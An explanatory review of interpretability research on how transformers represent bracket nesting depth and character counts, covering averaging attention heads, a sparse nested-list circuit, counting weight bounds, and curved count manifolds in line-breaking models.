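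## First view: depth is a quantity along one direction

The magnitude code is the simplest of the four accounts, because the depth takes up only one direction in the residual stream. Any later component can read the depth with a dot product, which queries, keys and feed-forward units compute anyway. The code is also easy to produce, since a single attention head can write it without learning where to attend.

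### How an average comes to contain the depth

The construction goes back to *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020). *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer parts, includes a version for Dyck-1.

Suppose an attention head assigns the value +1 to each opening bracket, −1 to each closing bracket, and 0 to the start token, and attends uniformly to all tokens so far. The values sum to the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, which is the depth d. Attention averages the values, so the head outputs d/t, where t is the number of tokens so far, including the start token.

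On `( ( ) (` the head computes the following:

| Token | Value | Depth | Tokens so far | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `(` | +1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| `(` | +1 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| `)` | −1 | 1 | 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| `(` | +1 | 2 | 5 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

The string reaches depth 2 twice, and the output is 0.67 the first time and 0.40 the second, at the end of the string. The output after the first bracket, where the depth is only 1, is 0.50, which is larger than the output at the end. At any single position, though, the output is exactly proportional to the depth. A linear probe fitted and tested at one position would therefore score perfectly there but would be wrong at other positions.

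A transformer can't store a plain count that grows without limit. According to Yang and colleagues, all of its activations stay within a fixed range, however long the input, provided that its positional encodings do. A ratio such as d/t, by contrast, always stays between −1 and 1.

The same head can handle Shuffle-k, with a separate value for each bracket type. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal give each type two entries, one for the ratio and one for its negative. A feed-forward layer that sets negative numbers to zero then leaves the first entry positive if that type has unclosed brackets, and the second positive if it has too many closing ones. They trained transformers on these languages and found that the learned intermediate values correlated strongly with those in the construction. So gradient descent can produce something close to this code, at least in small models trained only on formal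 languages.

### What survives the division by length

Because t is positive, d/t has the same sign as the depth d. This is enough for Dyck-1, where only the sign of the depth matters.

The output does not determine the exact depth. An output of 0.40 can mean a depth of 2 after four brackets or a depth of 6 after fourteen, since 2/5 = 6/15. No later layer can distinguish these cases from this number alone, whatever its weights.

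Even the zero test has a practical limit. After n tokens, the smallest positive output is 1/n. A feed-forward layer computes a continuous function, so its output can't jump from 0 to 1 as soon as its input exceeds zero. The output has to rise over some interval, and Yang and colleagues show that this interval can be no wider than about 1/n if the final answer is to be exactly 0 or 1. To check that the depth never fell below zero, the model must average the errors over the string a second time, which reduces the maximum width to 1/n². A model with fixed weights can therefore give an exact answer only up to some maximum length. On longer strings, it would need a threshold that depends on the length.

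### A second channel turns the depth into an angle

The start token can supply the missing token count, as in Hayakawa and Sato's construction. If the start token has the value 1 in a second channel and every bracket has 0 there, the head that computes d/t also returns 1/t.

With both numbers, a feed-forward unit can compare the depth with any fixed value. For example, the depth exceeds 3 exactly when d/t − 3 × (1/t) is positive, which is a sign test like the one for zero. A model that needs to distinguish all depths up to 20 could use a separate unit for each threshold.

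Normalization can also remove the length. After `( (` the pair is (2/3, 1/3), and after `( ( ) (` it is (2/5, 1/5). The second pair is shorter but points in the same direction. Scaling a pair to unit length gives (d, 1)/√(d² + 1), which does not contain t. The pair's angle from the second channel's axis is arctan(d).

| Depth | Angle | Size along the depth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0 |
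| 1 | 45° | 0.707 |
| 2 | 63.4° | 0.894 |
| 10 | 84.3° | 0.995 |
| 11 | 84.8° | 0.996 |

Depth 2 now has the same code wherever it occurs. The price is resolution. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 turns the pair by 18.4 degrees, but going from 10 to 11 turns it by only half a degree. (The second view starts from the objection that one dimension gives too little resolution.)

Layer normalization can do the rescaling. Yang and colleagues describe a version with four entries, x, 1, −x and −1. These entries have a mean of zero, so layer normalization only rescales them. The construction first uses a linear map to mask out everything else in the residual stream. An ordinary transformer has no such mask, so a given depth fixes only the ratio between the two channels, and their sizes still vary from token to token.

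A trained model could thus use an average directly, even though the average's scale changes with length, or it could learn to correct for length. The clearest circuit researchers have found in a trained model does not correct for length.

### A nested-list circuit in a code model

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing almost all of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In an ordinary "dense" model, every neuron connects to every residual channel (one entry of the residual stream), and a single concept tends to spread over many neurons and channels. When each neuron can connect to only a few channels, training favors keeping each concept in one place.

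After each weight update, they kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the fraction they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. They also limited the activations so that about one in four was nonzero at each point where the model reads or writes them. Most of the models had eight layers, a width of 2,048, a context of 256 tokens and no positional encodings.

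To find the part of a model that performs a given task, Gao and colleagues pruned the rest:

1. They defined a node as a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a component reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.
2. They gave every node an on-off switch. A node that is off keeps its average activation over the training data, whatever the input.
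3. They trained the switches to keep both the error on the task and the number of active nodes low.
4. They stopped at the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance.

Across 20 simple Python tasks, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task.

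One task requires the model to close a list with `]` if the list is flat and with `]]` if it is nested. After pruning, Gao and colleagues simplified the circuit by hand to seven nodes and four edges. It works as follows:

1. **Detecting brackets.** The embedding of an opening square bracket writes to three residual channels. In layer 2, an attention head adds these together in one value channel, which is active at every opening bracket.
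2. **Averaging.** The head's queries are almost zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to everything so far. It writes the average of the bracket detector to residual channel 1249. The size of this channel's activation encodes the depth.
3. **Applying a threshold.** A second head, in layer 4, uses channel 1249 as its query. This head has an attention sink, a learned constant in the softmax denominator that absorbs attention when no token scores high enough. In a flat list, the scores are far below the sink and the head outputs almost nothing. In a nested list, they are far above it, and the head writes a positive value to another channel, which raises the probability of `]]`.

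The first head computes almost exactly the average derived above, except that, as Gao and colleagues describe the circuit, it counts only opening brackets and does not subtract closing ones. Channel 1249 therefore measures how frequent opening brackets have been, which is a good substitute for depth on the lists in this task. Gao and colleagues also report that one node in the circuit takes three distinct values, for positions outside a list, in a flat list and in a doubly nested list. This is direct evidence of a magnitude code for depths 0, 1 and 2, but it does not show whether the code would extend to depth 10.

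The seven-node diagram also simplifies the model. Layer 3 writes to channel 1249 too, with values that closely follow those from layer 2. Gao and colleagues removed layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate. To check that layer 3's contribution was redundant, they replaced it with a linear function of layer 2's. This raised the model's average loss on code by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so most of it was redundant but not all. They warn that such rescaling can hide a concept that is spread over several places.

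A more basic problem with treating this circuit as evidence about ordinary language models is that weight-sparse training penalizes codes that spread a concept over many channels. The training method may therefore partly explain why depth turns up in a single channel. The circuit shows that training can produce a magnitude code and a working computation that uses it, but we need evidence from dense models to know whether they use one too.

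### Longer lists and stray brackets

A circuit that averages over the context and compares the result with a fixed threshold should fail in predictable ways. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets among its first 20 tokens. The average is 0.1, the same as for a flat list with one opening bracket among 10 tokens. If the nested list keeps growing, its average eventually drops below any fixed threshold, and the model should wrongly close it with `]`.

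Gao and colleagues tested the full, unpruned model and found this failure. On long nested lists, the model wrongly predicted `]`, and its errors tracked the decline of channel 1249. They call this context dilution. In a second test, they raised the average by putting unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list, and the model predicted `]]`.

The dilution attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues derived the attack from the sparse circuit, and it carried over to models whose circuits they hadn't analysed. This is the best evidence in the paper that the mechanism isn't just a product of sparse training. But the evidence is behavioural, and a dense model that finds the open bracket by attention could also get worse on long lists, because softmax gives every token some weight and the extra tokens can take weight away from the bracket. The result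 makes it more likely that the dense models use an averaging mechanism, but doesn't show that they do. These models were also far weaker than present-day language models.

The second channel described earlier would remove this weakness because the model could compare d/t with a multiple of 1/t, a threshold that shrinks at the same rate as the signal. The nested-list circuit has no equivalent. Training on contexts of at most 256 tokens may have put too little pressure on the model to learn one.

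### The cost of counting to L

One attention layer can still count exactly, but it needs larger weights to avoid dilution over a longer range. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, calculated how much larger the weights must be.

The model has one attention head and no feed-forward layer, positional encoding or residual connection. The input is a string of at most L spaces and letters, followed by a boundary token, and the task is to count the spaces. A regression read-out takes the dot product of the boundary token's final vector with a learned vector w and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. B is the smallest limit on the length of the trainable vectors that still allows the model to count correctly on every input.

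Spaces only add to the count, whereas nesting depth can also go down. The lower bounds still apply to a model of this type that has to report depths up to L, because they hold even for inputs with only one kind of symbol, and in a string of only opening brackets, the depth is the number of brackets so far.

For a fixed vector dimension, B grows in proportion to L if there is no normalization after attention. With "bare" post-normalization, which is layer normalization after attention without the learned scale and shift, B grows as L^(3/2). With a learned scale, called a gain, B grows only as L^(3/4).

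This order is surprising because normalization erases a vector's length, yet one of the normalized models needs the fewest resources of the three. The shapes on which the counts lie explain the order.

Without normalization, the head's output is a weighted average of the embeddings. Let γ be the attention weight on the boundary token relative to the weight on one space. After n spaces and no letters, the output lies n/(n + γ) of the way along the line segment from the boundary token's embedding to the space's embedding. With γ = 1, the fractions are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the same as uniform attention gives for a string of opening brackets after a start token. The points get closer together as n grows, so no linear read-out can turn them into equal steps.

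If γ is very large, all counts up to L stay near the start of the segment, where n/(n + γ) is almost n/γ and the steps are almost equal. The head then nearly adds up the spaces instead of averaging them. Multiplying n/(n + γ) by γ gives the count minus n²/(n + γ), and this shortfall must stay below one half.

For L = 100, a γ of 20,000 is enough. At n = 100, the prediction is 20,000 × 100/20,100 = 99.502, which rounds to 100. The attention score only has to rise by the natural logarithm of γ, about 10, but the read-out must magnify the position along the segment 20,000 times. It can split this factor between the space's embedding and w, each with a length of √20,000, or about 141. Since γ has to grow as L², each of the two lengths grows as L.

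Normalization rescales the head's output to a fixed length, which cancels the softmax denominator. The result then depends on the weighted sum before the division, and every space adds the same vector to this sum. The sums for different counts are evenly spaced points on a line, and normalization projects them onto a circular arc. If the contributions of the boundary token and the spaces are at right angles, a count of n spaces becomes the angle arctan(ω × n), where ω is the size of one space's contribution divided by the size of the boundary token's. The depth code described earlier is the case ω = 1.

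A small ω again keeps all counts near the start. The read-out then predicts n/√(1 + ω²n²). For L = 100, an ω of 0.001 gives 99.504 at n = 100, which rounds to 100. The magnification is 1/ω = 1,000, compared with 20,000 on the segment.

The arc needs less magnification because it stays nearly straight for longer. In both cases, a divisor shrinks the prediction, and for a count of 100 the prediction must not shrink by more than half a percent. On the segment, the divisor grows in direct proportion to the spaces' contribution, so that contribution can be at most half a percent of the boundary token's. On the arc, the divisor depends on the square of the ratio between the two contributions, so the spaces' contribution can reach 10% of the boundary token's before the divisor has grown by half a percent.

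Whether the smaller magnification leads to smaller weights depends on how many vectors share it. After bare normalization the representation has a fixed length, so larger embeddings don't help and w must supply all of the magnification. With a learned gain, w and the gain multiply each other and can share it. The constructions that Shaffy and colleagues give for a vector of 16 entries need roughly these lengths:

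| After attention | Growth of B | L = 100 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | L | 59 | 5,900 |
| Bare post-normalization | L^(3/2) | 250 | 250,000 |
| Post-normalization with learned gain | L^(3/4) | 19 | 595 |

(The 59 in the first row comes from a more careful choice of γ and w than the one worked through above.)

Softmax causes the growth in the first row. If a head uses its scores directly as weights, without dividing by their total, each space adds a fixed amount, and a model with fixed parameters can count exactly at every input length. Post-normalization brings the growth back because it divides the vector by its own length, which depends on the count.

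Most current transformers normalize before each component, not after it. With a learned gain, this placement gives the same growth as no normalization, in proportion to L. Without a gain, the attention scores are bounded, so γ is too, and no weights work beyond a certain length. That maximum length is between 27 and 110 for 16 dimensions. It grows exponentially with the square root of the dimension, so it is extremely large at ordinary model widths. Trainable query and key maps, which Shaffy and colleagues hold fixed, remove the maximum. In a model with several layers, the next layer also normalizes the count before reading it, so neither the "before" nor the "after" result describes a real language model exactly.

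Training doesn't always find the weights that the theorems prove exist. Shaffy and colleagues trained the unnormalized model with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, for 20 to 100 million updates. It counted correctly on about 97 to 99% of held-out inputs, but only one of 12 runs was correct on every possible input. The vectors became long enough early in training, while γ lagged far behind. With a different optimizer and a cap on each vector's length, the unnormalized and bare models' range of correct counting grew with the cap about as predicted. The model with a learned gain counted at least ten times as far as the others for all caps of 100 or more, but its range grew more slowly than the theory allows. With a cap of 1,000, it reached 10,000, although a known set of weights reaches 20,000.

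### One output per count

A classification read-out avoids the growth in weights. The model has a separate output vector for each possible count and returns the count with the highest score, instead of computing one number and rounding it.

Regression has to turn unequal gaps into equal steps, and stretching the smallest gaps requires large weights. Classification only has to tell the counts apart. The points on the segment get closer together but never coincide or change order. Let t_n be the position of count n, and let the score for count c be t_n² − (t_n − t_c)². The score is highest at c = n, where the squared distance is zero. The t_n² terms cancel, so the score is linear in t_n, with weights below 2 for every L.

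The classifier needs more storage than regression. For counts up to 1,000 and a vector of 16 entries, its read-out contains 17,017 numbers, compared with 16 for regression. The winning margin also shrinks as L grows, so the model must compute its scores more precisely. In the trained classifiers, the smallest margin fell from about 10⁻³ for L = 100 to 10⁻⁶ for L = 1,000.

The "bounded weights" don't include a multiplier that Shaffy and colleagues had to apply to all the scores to train these classifiers. The multiplier reached about 350,000 for L = 1,000, and they divided it out before reporting the size of the weights. It doesn't change which count scores highest, but without it neighbouring counts have almost equal probabilities and training gets very little signal. A language model that has to assign a high probability to the right count would need this magnification somewhere.

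Predicting brackets usually requires only one or two thresholds on the depth, which is less than either read-out provides. A full read-out is needed when the exact depth matters, for example when a later layer uses it to find the matching bracket.

Shaffy and colleagues also studied how Qwen3-4B, an open general language model with about four billion parameters, represents counts. They asked it how often a letter occurred in a sequence of 256 items, and averaged its internal vectors for each count from 1 to 100. In the last layer, neighbouring counts between 91 and 100 were less than half as far apart as those between 1 and 10. The segment can't explain this crowding by itself, because all the sequences had the same length. At a fixed length, an average is exactly proportional to the count, so the counts would be evenly spaced.

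The vectors for counts 1 to 10 had an effective dimension of 1.3, so they lay nearly on a straight line, as a magnitude code would require. For counts 91 to 100 the effective dimension was 6.8. In this model, a single direction therefore describes small counts well but large counts poorly.

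## Second view: a count is a point on a curve in several dimensions

On the second view, models usually spread counts over several dimensions, as Qwen3-4B does with large counts. The counts lie on a curve called the feature manifold. A single number gives a point's position along the curve, but the curve itself spans several dimensions.

The strongest evidence comes from a task without brackets. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text.

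### The line-breaking task

Many texts that language models learn from, such as email archives and court rulings, limit each line to a fixed number of characters. A model receives these texts only as a sequence of token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token contains. To predict a line break, it must count the characters since the previous break, infer the line width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word still fits.

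One of the prompts that Gurnee and colleagues use has lines of at most 50 characters and stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called". That last line has 42 characters, which leaves eight. The word "aluminum" needs nine, including the space before it, so the right next token is a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted the breaks with high probability.

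### 150 counts in six dimensions

At first the count looks like a magnitude code. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts it with an R² of 0.985. (R² is the share of the variation in the true counts that the probe accounts for.)

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the layer 2 vectors separately for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. It took six directions to capture 95% of the variance in these 150 averages, whereas points on a straight line would need only one. The averages form something like a helix in the first three directions and a more complicated twist in the next three.

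The linear probe can still do well because a helix also advances along its axis, so the probe can read the position along that axis and ignore the rest. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about five characters. A second kind of probe, which treats the 150 counts as separate classes and can use the whole curve, also had a typical error of five. So the extra dimensions don't seem to make the count easier for an outside probe to read, and if they help, they must help the model's own computation.

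Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by looking at sparse features, after regression probes alone had failed to reveal it. The features came from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but reads several layers at once. Ten of its ten million features respond to the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65, and the ranges get wider at larger counts. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Rebuilding the 150 averages from these ten features alone gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks at the features' directions.

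### How attention heads build the curve

The count comes mainly from attention heads in the first two layers. Each important head attends to the last newline by default. For the first few tokens of a line it attends only to the newline, and after that it spreads its attention over a window of recent tokens.

A token is about four characters long on average, so the number of tokens since the newline gives a rough character count. One head in the first layer attends to the newline for about four tokens and then looks back over as many as eight. While it attends only to the newline, its output favours counts near 4 × 4 = 16. Once the newline has dropped out of its window, at least twelve tokens have passed, and its output favours counts near 12 × 4 = 48. The head then uses the embeddings of the tokens in its window to adjust this estimate, raising it if they are longer than average and lowering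 it if they are shorter.

The output of a single head of this kind moves along a nearly straight line. The path bends when the model sums the outputs of heads with different windows. Suppose one head's output changes only during the first 40 characters of a line of text, and a second head's only between 40 and 80. If they write in different directions, their sum moves in the first head's direction until character 40, then turns a corner and moves in the second's. With more heads and overlapping ranges, the corners become a smooth curve.

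The five most important heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The second layer's heads also read the first layer's estimate, so they start from an already curved representation and sharpen it.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Each newline token represents the length of the line it ends as a point on a second curve, much like the first. (How the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines is still unclear.) Later attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the two curves, using the current token's count as the query and the newline's line width as the key. Each head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that a given count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is almost full,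 and the same weights work for every line width.

Suppose, as a simplification, that counts and widths lie on a circle and each character is worth 2 degrees, so that a count of 45 is at 90 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If the head rotates every count forward by 10 degrees, a count of 45 lands on a width of 50, and a count of 75 lands on a width of 80. The score is the cosine of the angle between the rotated count and the width, so it is highest when five characters remain.

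With one circle this peak is very broad. At a count of 40, which is five characters off, the points are 10 degrees apart and the score is still 0.985. Adding dimensions can sharpen the comparison. On a second circle where each character is worth 6 degrees, the same error gives an angle of 30 degrees and a score of 0.87. Counts that are 60 characters apart share a point on the second circle, but they are at different points on the first.

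Haiku also uses several boundary heads with different offsets, usually in sets of about three. In one set, the first head's output is almost the same whether 5 or 17 characters remain. The second head's output changes most between 10 and 20 remaining characters, and the third's between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs is different for each number of remaining characters. These sums lie on a curve, and two dimensions capture 92% of their variance.

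### Deciding whether the word fits

The model must now compare the number of remaining characters with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at about 90% of the model's depth for each number of remaining characters and each length of the next token. The two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions. When the model adds the two vectors, a flat plane can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't, just as a diagonal line on a grid separates the squares where the row number exceeds the column number from the rest.

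On real text, this plane identifies the positions of line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, which means it ranks a random position with a break above a random position without one 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's predictions of the next word.

The curves at this stage are only slightly bent. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a simpler shape is enough because both quantities run only from 1 to about 15.

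### Interventions

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the curve's main directions from one early layer. The loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of random directions.

The researchers also changed the count directly in the aluminum prompt. They subtracted the average vector for the true count of 42 and added the average vector for a different count, at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they restricted the change to the six dimensions of the curve. The same kind of replacement in the two-dimensional code for remaining characters also controlled the prediction.

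These experiments are good evidence that the model uses this six-dimensional space. But the space contains the helix's axis as well as its bends, so both experiments would also have worked if only the axis mattered.

The third test targeted the counting heads. In records of code changes, the characters `@@` mark a place where a reader might want to restart the count, and some heads that normally look back to the last newline also attend to `@@`. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted `@@` into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length, the model no longer predicted the newline properly. They then tried 180 two-character insertions, most of which lowered the newline's probability only moderately from 0.79. A few lowered it much more, and nearly all of these were code symbols or delimiters, such as `>>`, `}}` and `||`. Insertions that drew more of the counting heads' attention away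 from the newline tended to lower the probability more. This supports the account of how the heads count, though a counter along a straight line that restarted at each newline would be just as easy to disturb.

### Does the model need the bends?

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a single direction would not be enough.

One advantage of a curve is that a single matrix can shift every count by the same amount, and the attention score then depends on the difference between the count and the line width. If both were magnitudes along one direction, the score could only multiply them. A line of 60 characters with 2 remaining would score 58 × 60 = 3,480, and a line of 120 characters with 91 remaining would score 29 × 120 = 3,480, so no threshold could separate the nearly full line from the mostly empty one.

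This rules out a single direction, but it doesn't require six. A constant second channel, like the one a start token supplies in the first view, is enough to compute the difference. A query of (count, 1) and a key of (1, −width) give a score of count minus width, which is −2 for the first line and −91 for the second. A straight line cannot produce a peak, because the score for any one newline is a linear function of the query and can only keep rising or keep falling along the line. The boundary heads' responses do peak, each at a different distance from the margin. These peaks are consistent with a curve, although competition from other tokens in the softmax could also make attention to the newline fall again. Once layer normalization has scaled the pair (count, 1) to a fixed length, it lies on an arc, so the first view with a constant channel is already a two-dimensional version of the second.

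The stronger reason to use more dimensions is that they make neighbouring counts easier to tell apart. To keep 150 counts a fixed distance apart on a straight line through the origin, the largest must have 150 times the norm of the smallest, and large norms are undesirable. If the norms stay small, neighbouring counts lie too close together for a noisy model to separate. Normalization makes this worse because it projects the line onto an arc of at most 180 degrees, leaving an average of at most 1.2 degrees between neighbours.

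A winding curve can be longer at the same norm, which leaves more room between counts. For example, a closed curve in six dimensions can make one turn in the first pair of dimensions, two in the second and three in the third, with equal weight on each pair. This curve is about 780 degrees long, so 150 counts can be spaced 5.2 degrees apart along it.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, ran an experiment that bears on both arguments. They found a helix for the character count at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They then trained small changes to the weights of the layers up to that point. The training only rewarded moving the internal counts closer to a chosen shape, not breaking lines correctly. Afterwards they measured how many characters too early the model broke its lines.

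| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| No training | 13.5 |
| Exact count along one direction | 7.9 |
| Evenly spaced points along one direction | 8.4 |
| Circle in two dimensions | 8.2 |
| Helix in three dimensions | 7.3 |
| Helix in three random dimensions | 10.6 |
| Correct line breaks (ordinary training) | 4.6 |

The helix gave the largest improvement of the internal targets, but a target along one direction gave about 90% as much. On this evidence, the bends help, but much less than one would expect from the two arguments.

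The comparison is imperfect, however, because training the position along one direction doesn't flatten the curve, and the other dimensions may have improved too. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix from a trained model into the original one, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters, so most of the benefit came from changes outside the three dimensions they had trained. A more direct test would flatten the curve onto its axis while the model is running and check whether the model can still break lines.

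### Why the curve ripples

Seen in three dimensions, the curve has ripples, which also appear in the similarities between counts. Each count's vector is similar to those of nearby counts, points partly away from those of counts somewhat further off, and is slightly similar again to those of counts further still. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, after the oscillation that follows a sharp peak in a filtered signal.

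They explain it with a physical model of 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others. The points form a closed loop to avoid special behaviour at the ends. The repulsion pushes distant points apart, but they can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so the loop folds back and forth. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions makes the curve bend more.

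One can also derive the ringing with a little algebra. Ideally, each count would be similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to everything else. With 150 dimensions this is easy. The best copy in fewer dimensions, in the least-squares sense, keeps only the slowest waves in the similarity pattern and drops the rest. For 150 counts on a loop in five dimensions, with equal weight on a constant, one wave per loop and two waves per loop, the similarities are:

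| Distance between counts | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.00 |
| 45 | −0.25 |
| 60 | 0.00 |
| 75 | 0.20 |

The similarity rises at a distance of 75 because there are too few waves to keep it at zero. This rise can cause errors in a head that compares counts, but softmax suppresses the smaller scores.

Only some of the curves that such packing produces are useful for a comparison, because the boundary heads need a linear map that slides the whole curve along itself. Curves from the physical simulation generally don't have such a map, but curves made from regular waves do, because shifting the count rotates each pair of dimensions. When Gurnee and colleagues fitted Haiku's averages with regular waves, the waves explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, so Haiku's curve is close to the useful kind. The mismatch comes partly from the wider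 spacing of features at large counts.

The ripples are therefore the best solution to a specific packing problem. This might explain why they appear, but it doesn't prove that training solves the same problem.

### Numbers on a helix

Models also use circles to represent quantities other than the character count. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three mid-sized language models represent whole numbers. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) summarises their finding as a generalised helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The helix combines a linear component that grows with the number and a circle for each period. Activation patching confirmed that the models use it for addition and subtraction.

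Short periods solve the resolution problem differently. On the circle with period 10, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart however large they are, but 27 and 37 fall on the same point. The longer period and the straight direction distinguish them. Adding a given number corresponds to turning each circle by a fixed angle.

Todd and colleagues also compared lines and circles on questions such as "What month is four months after June?", for which Llama-3.1-8B uses circles with periods that suit base-10 addition. The original model answered 36.3% correctly. Training its internal values towards evenly spaced points on a line raised this to 60.5%, and training towards ideal circles raised it to 73.3%. The gap between lines and circles is wider here than for line breaks. But copying only the improved circles into the original model again did almost nothing, raising accuracy to 37.3%. Most of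 the improvement came from a cleaner representation of the sum, in directions they hadn't trained.

### The curve in other models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the curve in several families of open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and fitted a linear probe for the count at every layer. They also fitted a steady rotation to the first two principal components to estimate how many characters make one full turn.

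| Model | Best layer | R² of probe | Variance in three dimensions | Characters per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | 155.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | 154.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% | 154.7 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 177.1 |

The first three models have a smooth curve, as Haiku does. Sinii and Balagansky could check sparse autoencoder features in two of them, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and these features respond to limited ranges of counts, as in Haiku. But the probes are less accurate than Haiku's, the signal peaks in later layers, and nearly all the variance lies in three dimensions, compared with six in Haiku.

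GPT-2 has only a weak version and is also bad at predicting line breaks. GPT-2 models predicted 12% to 20% of them, compared with 64% for Pythia-410m, which is smaller than the largest GPT-2. Sinii and Balagansky attribute this more to training data than to size.

The number of characters per turn calls for caution because, in the models with a clear curve, it is almost the same as the line width in the test. The "helix" therefore makes only about one turn. Todd and colleagues got the same figure for Llama with the same width, and the curve doesn't start a second turn at larger counts. Unlike Kantamneni and Tegmark's number circles, which repeat many times, this curve is more like a bent line than a regular cycle.

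Sinii and Balagansky's results are correlational, but Todd and colleagues tested Llama by removing directions from its activations. Removing the curve's top three principal components at layer 5 raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. Strangely, removing the three directions of their probes, which they later used for the helix target, had little effect at widths up to 150. The probes and PCA thus gave different directions for the same count, and the model relied mainly on those from PCA.

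Gemma 3 4B fits the second view less well. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at widths from 30 to 80 characters and plotted the average activations at each position. In the early layers the plot looks like a line with its far end compressed, and a smooth spiral appears only around layers 18 to 22 of 34. Yet interventions on the count's subspace had more effect in layers 0 to 5. The model seems to do much of its counting with a nearly straight code and to form the spiral later, when the task depends on it less. Shabalin and Piotrowski still chose the later layers for their analysis, partly because deleting neurons there slightly reduced accuracy. Of the eight cleanest count features at layer 20, seven closely followed the activity of a single neuron.

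In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari studied a small transformer trained only on line breaks and found that the curve appears in a fairly sudden transition, at the same time as the model's line breaks become accurate. Deleting the count's subspace had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve took shape.

The boundary mechanism also appears in a different task. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct two random strings of equal length, then a third string of the same kind. The model stores the length of the earlier strings at the delimiters that close them. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at those delimiters with ones from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end earlier.

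Three attention heads in layer 18 compare the current position with the stored length. Positions lie on one curve and lengths on another, and the heads' weights align the curves so that each position is closest to the length that equals it. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the end, as the boundary heads in Haiku do. This similarity makes the motif look general, at least for lengths of up to 49 characters, the range tested.

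### From characters to nesting depth

The main objection to applying these findings to brackets is that a character count has a modest range and no nesting. In the line-breaking studies, the count mostly ranges up to 150, and it rises until the next newline and then resets to zero. Nesting depth must return to its earlier value after a nested block of any length. Haiku's counting heads estimate the count from a window of recent tokens, but the bracket that determines the current depth may be thousands of tokens back. Errors also matter more for depth, because being off by one level can make a model close the wrong bracket, while a character count can usually be off by five with little effect.

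The resolution argument is also much weaker for nesting depth, because depths in ordinary text are small. Haiku uses flatter, lower-dimensional codes for quantities with a small range. By Gurnee and colleagues' reasoning, a depth between 0 and 10 should need fewer dimensions than a count up to 150.

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) seems to be the only published direct study of the geometry of bracket depth in general language models. It covers depths 0 to 10 in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, using 3,000 bracket sequences, half synthetic and half from code. In the middle and later layers of all three models, a single direction accounted for more than 90% of the variance between the average vectors for the different depths.

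Bassi and Tomar present this as a replication of the curved manifold for character counts, but it is closer to the first view because nearly all the variance lies in one dimension. It may not even encode depth. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction and only depth 0 differs clearly, so the pattern may reflect little more than whether a token is inside or outside brackets.

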